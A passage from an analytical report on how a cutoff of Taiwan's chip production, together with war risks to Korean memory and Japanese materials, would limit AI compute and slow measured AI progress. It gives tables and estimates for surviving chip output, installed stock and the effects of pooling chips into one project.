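Packaging is still the weak spot. The first AI wafer that TSMC made for Nvidia in Phoenix had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging, according to Jacobs in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*. In 2026, TSMC signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor Technology, an American packaging company, for Amkor to do some of this work in Arizona. Until such plants open, neither Nvidia nor Google can get its current accelerators made at any real scale without Taiwan.

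Samsung comes closest to covering every step of making AI chips. In South Korea it makes processors and high-bandwidth memory, and it also sells advanced packaging. But Nvidia and Google designed their current accelerators for TSMC's process, and Samsung is still trying to raise the share of working chips on its 2-nanometer lines. Tesla is the first big customer for Samsung's $45 billion project in Taylor, Texas.

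Intel makes advanced processors and does advanced packaging in the United States. Its packaging method, EMIB, is the main rival to CoWoS. But Intel lacks experience making other companies' best chips in volume. Stratechery's essay *TSMC Risk* argues that chip designers avoid Intel and Samsung because a failed product would cost them far more than they could save by switching.

Trump has said he expects the United States to account for half of chip manufacturing by the end of his term in 2029. Jacobs reports that the projects under way would raise American capacity by about 50% by 2030 but leave the country with only about 10% of world output. Jacobs's projection is much easier to believe, since 13 of the nearly 20 plants TSMC has in development are in Taiwan.

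### Moving a chip to another factory

If Taiwan were cut off, Nvidia couldn't send its files to Samsung and wait for chips to come back. Each foundry gives its customers a set of design rules and a library of small tested circuits that work only on its own process. To move, engineers have to:

1. rebuild the chip's layout from the new foundry's circuits, and check its speed and power use again;
2. license or redesign special parts, such as the connection to the memory;
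3. order new masks, the patterned plates that a lithography machine projects onto the wafer;
4. make test wafers, find the faults, correct the design and try again.

Each round of step 4 can take months, because the test wafers have to go through the whole fab. Stratechery says it takes years to get a chip working on a new process. Nvidia had Samsung make its 2020 gaming chips, so a move is possible, but it designed those chips for Samsung from the beginning.

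Nvidia could keep making its Blackwell accelerators in Arizona without a redesign, because the first fab there already runs a version of the process they use. To make its newer Rubin processors in Arizona, it would have to wait for the second fab.

The next obstacle is yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. The simplest textbook formula is Y = e^(−A×D), where A is the chip's area and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimeter. On a mature process with D = 0.1, a 1 cm² phone processor has a yield of about 90%, and an 8 cm² AI processor, roughly the size of an H100, has a yield of 45%. On a new process with D = 0.5, the phone chip's yield falls to 61%, which a company could accept, but the AI chip's falls to 2%. Real yields for AI processors are higher, because designers include spare sections and switch off the faulty ones, but an immature process still reduces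 the yield of large chips the most, so a foundry can be good enough to make phone chips but not AI accelerators.

Packaging also has yields, and a failed package wastes a good processor and the expensive memory around it. TSMC's yield on its current large CoWoS packages is over 98%, according to 周. A newcomer that ruined three in ten packages would lose a lot of memory when memory was hardest to get.

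The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much AI computing power Arizona could supply. Suppose all of Apple's 100 million chips measured 1 cm². A wafer would yield about 580 of them, so Apple would need about 170,000 wafers a year. Each wafer could instead yield about 29 processors the size of an H100, or about five million a year. Stanford's AI Index put the world's AI computing power at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, growing 3.3-fold a year (Yeh, 2026, *Taiwan critical to AI hardware resilience*). If growth held, the world would add about 39 million in 2026. So if Apple gave up its whole order, Arizona could supply perhaps an eighth of a year's new AI computing power. If many of the Apple chips are smaller than a phone processor, the order would take fewer wafers and Arizona could supply less.

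Tools are the last constraint on a new fab, and a cutoff might ease it slightly. TSMC's 13 projects in Taiwan must have many machines on order, which toolmakers could send to Arizona, Texas or Japan instead. But the machines need a finished building and people who know how to run them. TSMC's second Arizona building was complete by October 2026 and tools were being installed, with production due about a year later. A government in a hurry would probably do best to build packaging plants first, because they don't need ASML's most advanced machines.

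### Twenty months or fifteen years

The twenty-month figure cited in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* is plausible as an estimate of the technical gap between TSMC and its rivals. Samsung and Intel are perhaps a generation or two behind, and they have their own fabs, machines and engineers. But the figure doesn't describe how long a shortage would last, because Samsung and Intel don't have empty production lines and customers haven't already redesigned their chips. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says that building one new fab takes two to three years, which is longer than twenty months. TSMC built its first Arizona fab in peacetime, with engineers from Taiwan to help. It announced the fab in 2020 and reached volume production in late 2024, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026) reports.

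The fifteen-year figure dates from 2022, when American chip-policy specialists were discussing what would happen if Taiwan's whole chip industry disappeared and nobody outside could reach its workforce. They thought that replacing the industry would take trillions of dollars, and they doubted that new fabs elsewhere would get good yields without TSMC's engineers. That doubt looks weaker now. The Arizona fab, which hadn't made a chip in 2022, now has yields close to those in Taiwan, according to Zhang, though he has an interest in saying so and the plant had TSMC's help.

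*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on how states might compete over advanced AI, says that an invasion would remove the West's access to new AI chips. That would be nearly right for the first months, because of packaging, but less so as the American plants opened.

Judging by the dates, the first accelerators made in volume without Taiwan would probably come about two years after a cutoff, and output would take roughly four to six years to return to its pre-cutoff level. Reaching the level it would have had without a war could take a decade or longer. For AI, the useful estimate is therefore between twenty months and fifteen years, closer to twenty months.

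### How much new compute would survive

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much AI compute would still be delivered after a total cutoff. The rough estimate here assumes that the cutoff begins in January 2027 and that nothing leaves Taiwan for three years. In it, 100 units equal a year's output at the rate on the day before the cutoff.

Without a war, output would be 164 units in the first year and 1,023 in the third at Epoch AI's growth rate of 2.5-fold a year. If output doubled only every eighteen months, the figures would be 127 and 320. The slower path is more plausible because Wei expects TSMC's 2026 spending on new fabs to add almost nothing to output before 2028.

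Some accelerators would already be outside Taiwan when the cutoff begins. Epoch AI works out Nvidia's and AMD's inventories from their balance sheets, which don't show where the goods are and include unfinished ones. In late 2025, some Blackwell processors had left the fab but still needed packaging and memory, and in a cutoff they would be stuck. Manufacturing partners hold Google's and Amazon's finished chips. The middle case below assumes that two months of output, or 17 units, is already abroad.

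It also assumes that plants outside Taiwan start packaging accelerators halfway through the first year, at a tenth of the old rate, which adds 5 units. By the third year, it assumes that the second Arizona fab is running after a delay, Amkor's plant is open, and Samsung and Intel are making some redesigned chips. Together they make half as many accelerators as the industry did before the cutoff, each with 1.5 times the computing power, which gives 75 units.

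In the pessimistic case, there is one month of stock abroad and no packaging in the first year. In the third year, volume is a quarter of the old level, with chips 1.2 times as powerful. In the optimistic case, there are three months of stock abroad, and packaging runs at a fifth of the old rate from the middle of the first year. In the third year, volume is back to the old level, with chips twice as powerful.

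| Case | First-year output | Share of peacetime output | Third-year output | Share of peacetime output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 8 | 5–6% | 30 | 3–9% |
| Middle | 22 | 13–17% | 75 | 7–23% |
| Optimistic | 35 | 21–28% | 200 | 20–63% |

In the middle case, output more than triples between the first year and the third. But if the industry would have grown along the faster peacetime path, output falls as a share of what it would have been without a war. The second year may be the worst, because by then the labs would have installed the chips that were already abroad, and the new packaging plants would barely be open.

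The assumption about packaging matters most by the third year, and it is the one governments can act on before a war. Every case also assumes that South Korean memory and Japanese chip materials keep reaching the factories that still work, which is far from certain during a war in the seas between them.

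## South Korean memory and Japanese chip materials

American fabs alone would not restore the supply of AI chips. Nearly all high-bandwidth memory comes from East Asia, and the fabs depend on Japanese chemicals, wafers and machines.

### Where the memory comes from

Memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of AI accelerators by the end of 2025, up from roughly half at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Each new accelerator carries more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the earlier H200. In the second half of 2025, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon bought nearly all of the world's supply of this memory, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the ASML machines.

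A company makes HBM by thinning ordinary memory chips, called DRAM, and running thousands of tiny vertical connections through them. It then bonds eight, twelve or more of these chips on top of a base chip. One bad layer can ruin the stack, so even a company that makes good DRAM may need years to learn to make good HBM.

Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives these shares for the second quarter of 2026, which add up to 101% because of rounding:

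| Company | HBM share | Makes the memory chips in | Stacks them in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 50% | Icheon and Cheongju, South Korea | Icheon and Cheongju |
| Samsung | 33% | Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek, South Korea | Cheonan and Onyang, South Korea |
| Micron | 18% | Hiroshima, Japan, and Taichung, Taiwan | Mainly Taichung |

Micron is American, but its HBM comes from Japan and Taiwan, so a war over Taiwan could stop Micron's supply before it affected the Korean companies'. Micron is building a packaging plant in Singapore and a memory fab in Idaho, where it expects the first wafers in 2027. SK Hynix plans to open a packaging plant in Indiana in 2028, but it would stack chips flown in from South Korea.

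SK Hynix also depends on Taiwan. For HBM4, the memory generation that Nvidia's Rubin processors use, TSMC makes the base chip at the bottom of SK Hynix's stack, while Samsung makes its own. ITHome's *三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026) reports that Counterpoint expects Samsung to become the largest HBM supplier in 2027. That would make the world's memory supply a little less vulnerable to the loss of Taiwan, but it wouldn't protect that supply if the war reached South Korea.

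Either Korean company could partly make up for the loss of the other. Samsung's share rose from 15% to 33% in a year, so a supplier with the right fabs can grow quickly. No supplier could replace both. The middle estimate of surviving output assumes that, in the third year after a cutoff, plants outside Taiwan make half as many accelerators as the whole industry did before. If Korean memory production also stopped, there would be enough memory for only about 36% of the old number, even if Micron somehow doubled its output and moved all of it out of Taiwan. Third-year output would then fall from 75 units to 54, or to 27 if Micron moved its production without increasing it.

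Designers could make the available memory go further by putting less of it on each chip. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the memory in one B300 would be enough for more than three H100s. But large models would run less efficiently, because they would have to be spread over more chips, which would spend more of their time waiting for data from one another.

### When the memory would matter

Memory probably wouldn't limit accelerator production in the first year after the loss of Taiwan. Almost nobody outside Taiwan could package accelerators yet, so few plants could use Korean HBM. A shutdown in South Korea that year would cause little further loss of compute, but the same shutdown two years later, with packaging plants open in Arizona, could halve output.

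The American government could buy South Korea's HBM output during the first year of a war, so that the new packaging plants would have memory when they open. HBM keeps well in storage and is small enough to ship by air. Chinese companies have already stockpiled it. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung alone shipped seven million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, before new American export controls cut them off. At eight stacks each, that would be enough for nearly 900,000 accelerators, though many of the stacks were probably older types. Without a buyer like the American government, Samsung and SK Hynix would have a strong incentive to switch their HBM lines to ordinary DRAM, which has been selling at record prices.

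Stockpiling before a war is harder because the suppliers have sold everything they can make. *D램 시장 1년 새 5배 성장…삼성전자 1위 수성* (조) reports that the large new memory fabs won't start until 2028.

### What Japan supplies

Japan makes few advanced processors, but TSMC, Samsung and Intel all buy materials from the same handful of Japanese companies. The market shares below are round industry estimates. The estimates of how long stocks would last are rougher, since companies rarely publish those figures.

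| Input | What it does | Japanese share | How long stocks last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | Light-sensitive coating that takes the circuit pattern | About 90% of the most advanced types | Six months to a year before it spoils |
| Silicon wafers | The discs on which fabs build chips | About half | They keep well, but fabs usually hold only a few months' supply |
| Build-up film | Insulating layers in the base under a processor | Over 95%, from one company, Ajinomoto | Months, if kept cold |
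| Coating and developing machines | Spread the photoresist and wash it off after exposure | About 90%, nearly all from Tokyo Electron | The machines run for many years, with spare parts |

Photoresist is probably the worst of these to lose. A fab tunes its process to one supplier's recipe, and engineers need months of test wafers to approve another. Losing the film would be nearly as bad, since its maker, Ajinomoto, has hardly any competitors. Wafers would be easier to replace because German and Korean companies make them too, and a Taiwanese company, GlobalWafers, opened a plant in Texas in 2025. Without a supply of new coating machines, existing fabs could keep running the ones they have, but new fabs in Arizona and Texas couldn't start.

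Two past interruptions to Japan's supply of chip materials are a partial guide to what a war might do, though in both cases Japan was at peace and its suppliers wanted to deliver. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labor, Japan tightened export licensing on three chip chemicals bound for South Korea, which bought about nine-tenths of its photoresist from Japan. Stocks kept the fabs running, Samsung found some advanced resist at a partly Japanese-owned plant in Belgium, and Japan began to grant licenses within weeks. The Tohoku earthquake of 2011 stopped plants that made about a quarter of the world's silicon wafers. Stocks covered that gap too, and most of the plants were working again within a few months.

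### How a Pacific war would reach the two countries

Finished chips and photoresist can travel by air or leave from ports that face away from China, but fuel has to arrive by sea, and South Korea and Japan import nearly all their oil and gas. Before the Iran war, most of the oil that passed through the Strait of Hormuz went to China, India, South Korea and Japan, according to IBTimes Australia's *Iran Vows Waterway Will Never Return to Pre-War Status*. Much of the oil bound for South Korea and Japan then crosses the South China Sea. Tankers could instead go through Indonesia and east of the Philippines, which takes a few days longer, if crews and insurers would accept the risk. Both governments hold enough oil for several months but only enough liquefied gas for weeks, and gas generates about a third of Japan's electricity. South Korea has more nuclear power, which makes it less dependent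 on gas.

Attacks on American bases are the most direct way a war could reach chip companies in Japan and South Korea. The United States would need its airfields in Japan to defend Taiwan, so Chinese missiles might hit them in the first days. Most Japanese chip suppliers are far from Okinawa, where American forces are most concentrated. But Tokyo Electron makes its coating machines on Kyushu, the nearest of the main islands to Taiwan, and Sumco, a large wafer maker, has its biggest plants there. South Korea's chip industry is more exposed because Camp Humphreys, the largest American base overseas, and Osan Air Base are both in Pyeongtaek, the same city as Samsung's largest chip complex. A missile that missed the runway could stop production without hitting the fab, by causing vibration, dust or a power cut.

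North Korea could easily disrupt chip production further. The main South Korean fabs are within about 150 kilometers of the border, well inside missile range. North Korea might attack because American forces were busy elsewhere, or because Beijing asked it to. Even if it only moved troops, South Korea would call up reservists, including many of the engineers who run the fabs, and foreign suppliers would send their staff home.

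China could also act without missiles by cutting off minerals or taking over Korean factories on its soil. SK Hynix makes a large part of its ordinary DRAM at Wuxi, and Samsung makes storage chips at Xi'an. Neither plant makes HBM, but servers also need ordinary memory. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) puts the two Korean companies' share of all DRAM sales at 67%, against 9% for the Chinese maker CXMT.

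### If Seoul or Tokyo stayed out

South Korea might well try to stay neutral. It has a nuclear-armed neighbor to guard against, China is its largest trading partner, and no treaty obliges it to fight for Taiwan. If Seoul kept American forces on its soil out of the war, and Beijing did not interfere with its ports, the fabs would probably keep running and chipmakers could fly their memory to the United States.

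Beijing would want something in return for leaving Korean shipping alone, however. It could demand advanced HBM, which American rules have kept out of China since the end of 2024, or demand that Seoul stop selling to American companies. Washington would push the other way, with threats over tariffs and over licenses for the American tools that Samsung and SK Hynix need in their Korean fabs. If Seoul had to choose one customer, it would more likely keep the American one. But it might stay neutral and sell to both, which would help Chinese AI labs as well.

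Neutrality would be harder for Japan than for South Korea. The United States has promised to consult Tokyo before launching combat operations from Japanese bases, so Tokyo could refuse. But a refusal might decide the war over Taiwan, and with it Japan's own security. If Tokyo refused anyway, Japanese chemicals and film would keep crossing the Pacific, since many of the country's factories and ports are on its eastern side. Japanese toolmakers earn a large part of their income in China and would press to keep selling there. For materials, at least, a neutral Japan would supply the United States almost as well as an allied one, and perhaps better, since its suppliers would not be under attack.

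### The Strait of Hormuz as a partial test

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 interrupted chipmakers' supplies. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Tankers returned in June after an American agreement with Iran, according to World Oil's *Hormuz reopening gains momentum as tankers resume transit* (2026), but fighting resumed in early July. In late November, American forces were helping about 32 ships a day through the strait, which had handled 138 a day in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026).

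The chip industry's main worry was helium. Fabs use it to cool wafers and clear out impurities, and many steps have no substitute for it. The industry uses about a fifth of the world's supply, according to CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues*. Qatar produces about 30% of the world's helium as a by-product of natural gas, and in March Iranian strikes hit Ras Laffan, the complex that makes it. The Qataris said that restoring full operation would take at least three years.

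Taiwan looked the most exposed. Jingyue Hsiao's *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (2026) reports that Taiwanese chipmakers bought nearly 88% of their rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. South Korean manufacturers bought 64.7% of their helium from Qatar, according to The Korea Herald's *Iran tensions rattle chip supply chains, raise gas risks*. They could meet only about 20% of demand by recycling. Buyers can't easily stockpile liquid helium because it boils away after about 45 days in its shipping containers, according to VnExpress's *Khủng hoảng heli bủa vây ngành chip và bán dẫn* (2026).

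Even so, the fabs kept running. Samsung and SK Hynix started with four to six months of helium, a supplier told Reuters (*Helium Crisis Fear?*, Deccan Herald). They then paid extra for American helium. By July the United States was the leading source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data in Wang (2026), *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*. By October the spot price had tripled and American exports were up 70%, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. In November SK Hynix saw almost no chance of being affected, and a chemist who spoke to Marketplace for *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had heard of no plant shutdowns. SK Hynix has an interest in sounding calm, and the chemist gave only one person's impression, but Counterpoint also found that DRAM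 shipments, measured in bits, rose about 4% in the third quarter. Reports of its release disagree on whether that was over a quarter or a year.

Prices are weaker evidence of the war's effects. DRAM revenue rose 369% in a year, but the analysts who track it attribute the increase to AI data centers. Helium is a small part of a chip's cost, and a chipmaker can easily afford to pay three times the price. The shortage affected other buyers. A University of Chicago laboratory uses helium to cool its magnets, and its supplier told it to expect half of what it had used the year before. In March, a Bloomberg analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Global chip supply chain under threat as US-Iran conflict enters third week* predicted that a shortage would lead chipmakers to favor AI chips over less profitable ones. If he was right, AI labs would be among the last customers affected by one.

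Taiwan came closer to running short of power. It had only 11 days of liquefied gas in reserve, Tom's Hardware reported. Its government arranged gas shipments into May, restarted idle coal plants and bought coal from Indonesia and Australia.

Investors reacted within days. By late March, a fund that tracks Taiwanese shares had lost 6.75% since the war began, while its Japanese and South Korean counterparts had lost 10% and 15%, according to a Barron's article in Mint. Those figures cover only the war's first weeks, and the chipmakers seem to have recovered quickly. In May, Epoch AI listed TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix as Asia's three most valuable companies, excluding state-owned ones.

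The Hormuz closure therefore shows that a high import share from one country can overstate the danger. Taiwan had bought nearly nine-tenths of its rare gases from one supplier, and it replaced most of that supply within months by paying more. But the replacements came from countries with surplus gas, over sea routes away from any fighting. In a Pacific war, ships from the United States would be heading into the fighting. Chipmakers could concentrate on helium in 2026, whereas a war would cut off fuel, photoresist, memory and foreign engineers at the same time. Weapons makers would also be bidding for helium with government backing. Nobody attacked a fab in 2026, either. Eyck Freymann of the Hoover Institution told Barron's that a serious crisis in the Taiwan Strait would cause disruption "on a scale that makes Hormuz look manageable". Governments released 400 million barrels of oil to soften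 the Hormuz shock, but they have no similar reserve of chips.

### Chinese limits on minerals

China already has experience cutting off exports of materials. It has required export licenses for gallium and germanium since August 2023, and in December 2024 it banned sales of both to the United States. In April 2025 it extended the license requirement to seven rare-earth elements. That October it announced much wider controls, with special scrutiny for rare earths used in advanced chips, then suspended those controls and the gallium and germanium ban for a year under a truce with Washington. In July 2026 it temporarily banned helium exports, apparently to protect its own supply (Jingyue Hsiao, *China's temporary helium export ban*, 2026).

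China produces about 98% of the world's raw gallium and refines roughly nine-tenths of its rare earths, but its export controls have had little effect on AI chips so far. Most gallium goes into radio, radar, lighting and power chips, not the silicon processors that train models, and fabs use little germanium. Prices outside China more than doubled, and buyers found metal through third countries. The US Geological Survey used a model to estimate in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would cost the American economy about $3.4 billion, or around 0.01% of GDP. Nobody seems to have measured any loss of chip output, and no leading chipmaker has publicly said that the controls stopped a production line.

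Rare earths are the more serious threat because chipmaking machines depend on them. Lithography and etching tools use rare-earth magnets in their motors, and toolmakers coat the inside of etching chambers with yttrium compounds to protect them from the plasma. Yttrium prices outside China multiplied in 2025 after the licensing rules took effect. An existing fab could run for a long time on spare parts. But after losing Taiwan, the United States would be trying to build new fabs, packaging lines and memory plants all at once, and in the first two years it would need far more of these materials than in peacetime.

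## How far AI could advance on the chips already installed

If a war stopped new AI chips from leaving Asia, labs could keep training models on the chips already in American data centers. By the end of 2025, the main chip designers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 processors, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But labs would lose the growth in computing power behind frontier models, which has been several-fold each year in recent years.

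### What is installed and who has it

Epoch AI counts AI hardware in H100-equivalents, dividing the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do each second by the H100's figure. One of Google's seventh-generation TPU chips counts as about 2.3. These are rated speeds, and real performance varies. The 20 million also includes chips that were not yet installed. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* doesn't subtract chips that have worn out, though most of the stock is too new for that to matter much.

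The stock of AI chips tripled during 2025. Epoch AI estimates that new capacity has since kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, and that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped two million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026. That is a tenth of the roughly 20 million the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025. If sales in 2026 were 2.5 times those of 2025, the stock would reach a little over 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

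Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the stock at the end of 2025, and Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which would bring China's total to about two million, not much more than OpenAI alone was using.

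OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of their chips and rent them from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the five biggest American labs were using in December 2025:

| Lab | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
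| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The OpenAI figure is the best supported, because it is based on the company's own disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts of capacity and a separate calculation from its cloud bills gives nearly the same result. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the Anthropic figure relies on a memo about Anthropic that OpenAI wrote for its investors. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, which is 22% of the running stock if installation takes three months and 30% if it takes six.

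### How closely ability follows compute

Estimating how much a frozen stock of chips would slow AI requires a measure of AI ability and a rule that connects it to compute. The usual measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. A model with a two-hour horizon completes, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, and compute also grew exponentially.

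Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what should happen to the horizon when compute grows more slowly. Their argument has four steps:

1. The time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by A, the quality of the training methods: Y = F(A × C). Doubling A helps as much as doubling C.
2. Methods improve through experiments, which also use compute. In symbols, dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the compute spent on experiments. Because β is positive, ideas get harder to find, and the same experiments bring a smaller percentage gain as A rises.
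3. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.
4. If a lab divides its compute between experiments and training in steady proportions, then growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total compute. Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the methods stay the same.

If γ is constant, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. Whitfill and Anson Ho earlier estimated λ/β for OpenAI at about 0.95, and the new paper puts γ at about 0.45. With these estimates, a tenfold increase in compute makes the horizon nearly eight times longer. Bigger training runs alone would make it not quite three times longer, and the rest comes from better methods found through more experiments.

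The weak point is the assumption that γ is constant, so Whitfill and colleagues tested it on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family the developers used the same methods at several sizes, so compute varies while A stays the same. If γ is constant, the horizons should fall on straight lines with the same slope on a graph with logarithmic scales, and they nearly do. One shared slope accounts for 91% of the variation within the groups, across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute. That rises to 95% after correcting for Meta training every size of Llama on the same text. But most of the horizons are estimates from other benchmarks, and the line bends down a little at the top, which might mean that extra compute helps less and less. Whitfill and colleagues don't treat the test as decisive.

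If OpenAI's spending on compute follows its own forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028, a model that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 as in a straight extrapolation. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Distant milestones are delayed the most because more of the progress toward them would have to happen during the slowdown. If the bend at the top is real, the delays are longer still, and a week-long horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

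None of these projections includes a war. If they are right, AI progress will slow around the end of the decade even in peacetime, and anyone who measures a war's effect against today's trend will wrongly attribute some of that slowdown to the war.

### A cutoff in numbers

The trend has sped up since that paper appeared in November 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) put it at roughly four months. Suppose four months is right and the stock of chips grows 2.5 times a year, as it eventually will if new supply keeps growing at that rate.

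In a peaceful year, a stock of 100 chips grows to 250. If a war takes away 90% of the 150 new chips, the stock grows only to 115. That is 0.20 doublings instead of 1.32, so compute grows about six and a half times more slowly. Under the proportional rule, the time horizon would then double every 26 months instead of every four.

The same calculation works for other losses. In the table below, 5%, 13% and 21% are the pessimistic, middle and optimistic estimates of the share of the first year's supply that would survive the loss of Taiwan, assuming the industry would otherwise have stayed on its faster path. The last column starts from 16 hours because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) treats longer measurements as unreliable with its current tasks.

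| Share of new chips that still arrives | Stock after one year | Doubling time of the horizon | A 16-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 times | 4 months | 128 hours |
| 21% | 1.32 times | 13 months | 30 hours |
| 13% | 1.20 times | 21 months | 24 hours |
| 10% | 1.15 times | 26 months | 22 hours |
| 5% | 1.08 times | 51 months | 19 hours |

The middle estimate, which assumes a second year as poor as the first, puts the stock of compute after three years of war at about 2.1 times its size at the cutoff. Without a war it would have grown nearly sixteenfold. Compute would therefore grow about as much in three years of war as in ten months of peace, which leaves AI roughly 26 months behind. The delay is about 31 months under the pessimistic estimate and 20 months under the optimistic one.

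The proportional rule doesn't fully explain the recent speed-up, though. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, so under the rule the horizon should double every 6.8 months. That is close to the old seven-month trend but much slower than the recent four months. Labs may have moved compute into kinds of training that yield more progress, the measurements may be off near the top of METR's range, or AI tools may already be speeding up the research. If the extra progress doesn't need more chips, it would continue through a cutoff, and the horizon would double every eight or nine months with 90% of new chips lost, instead of every 26. The evidence doesn't settle which would happen.

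### Putting the chips in one project

The obvious response to a shortage is to divide the chips among fewer users. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI held perhaps a quarter of the world's running stock at the end of 2025. One project with the whole stock would have about four times as much as the three companies combined, an increase that would take 18 months at 2.5-fold annual growth. If 10% of new chips still arrived each year, a project that pooled everything on the day of the cutoff would stay ahead of the three companies' combined peacetime path for about 21 months and then fall behind it.

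Fourfold is in one way too low, because the three labs don't work together. The fairer comparison is with the largest single lab. It is also too high, because no government could command chips in every country. Taking OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents as the starting point, and three months for installation:

| Who pools | H100-equivalents | Compared with OpenAI alone | Months of peacetime growth |
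|---|---|---|---|
| The five biggest American labs | 6.1 million | 3.5 times | 16 |
| The five biggest American owners | 11.4 million | 6.5 times | 25 |
| Everyone in the world | 16 million | 9 times | 29 |

OpenAI has been growing faster than the industry, so measuring against its own fourfold growth makes each figure in the last column about a third smaller.

The installed chips are already busy. Their biggest owners rent them to other companies, train their own models on them, and use them to choose the ads and posts people see, though the data in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* aren't sufficient to rank these uses by size. Google's and Meta's advertising systems help fund their next chip purchases. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving its roughly one billion users. Cutting those users off would double its research compute, equal to about nine months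 of growth, but destroy most of its revenue. By June 2026, demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and chip rental prices had risen by about 30% that year. A cutoff would also take AI away from companies that had reorganized their work around it, in the middle of a war when the armed forces would want more of it.

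Even if the government had legal power to take the chips, combining them would be hard. About four million of Google's five million H100-equivalents are TPUs, much of Anthropic's compute is Amazon's Trainium chips, and OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia's. Software tuned for one kind runs badly on another until engineers rewrite it. Chips also exchange results constantly during a large training run, which is difficult when they are spread across several states. Experiments are easier to distribute because thousands of small runs can proceed separately, and most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Pooling would therefore increase the number of ideas that could be tested more than the size of the largest model. A pooled project might also save the compute that rival labs now spend duplicating each other's research, but it would have fewer independent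 teams to notice mistakes.

Labs can already gain computing power by renting it from competitors. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. During a cutoff, a lab with enough money could keep growing this way by outbidding everyone else, without an order from Washington.

For the same reason, pooling chips would add less the later a war comes. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. In a scenario from Epoch AI, they quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Taking everyone else's chips would then increase their compute by only a quarter, or about three months of growth.

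### Chips that break

Chips fail, and in a cutoff nobody could replace them. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that faulty processors or their memory interrupted training 220 times over 54 days on about 16,000 H100s. If every fault had permanently disabled a chip, about 9% of the chips would be lost in a year at that rate. The true rate of permanent loss is probably lower, because a repair or restart clears many faults.

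In the example with 90% of new chips lost, a 9% failure rate would cut the year's growth from 15% to 6% and lengthen the doubling time from 26 months to more than five years. But 9% of the stock is only about five weeks of growth at the old pace, so a year of failures would set a lab back by a little over a month. Over four years, the losses would add up to nearly a third of the original stock. Operators could strip dead servers for parts, but they would also run short of pumps, cables and power supplies, many of which come from Taiwan.

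The chips' age is a smaller problem. The stock has been growing 2.5-fold a year, so more than four-fifths of it is less than two years old. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it. Labs stop using chips for frontier training because better ones become available. In a cutoff, far fewer better chips would arrive, so labs could keep using old ones for as long as they ran.

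### Better methods on the same chips

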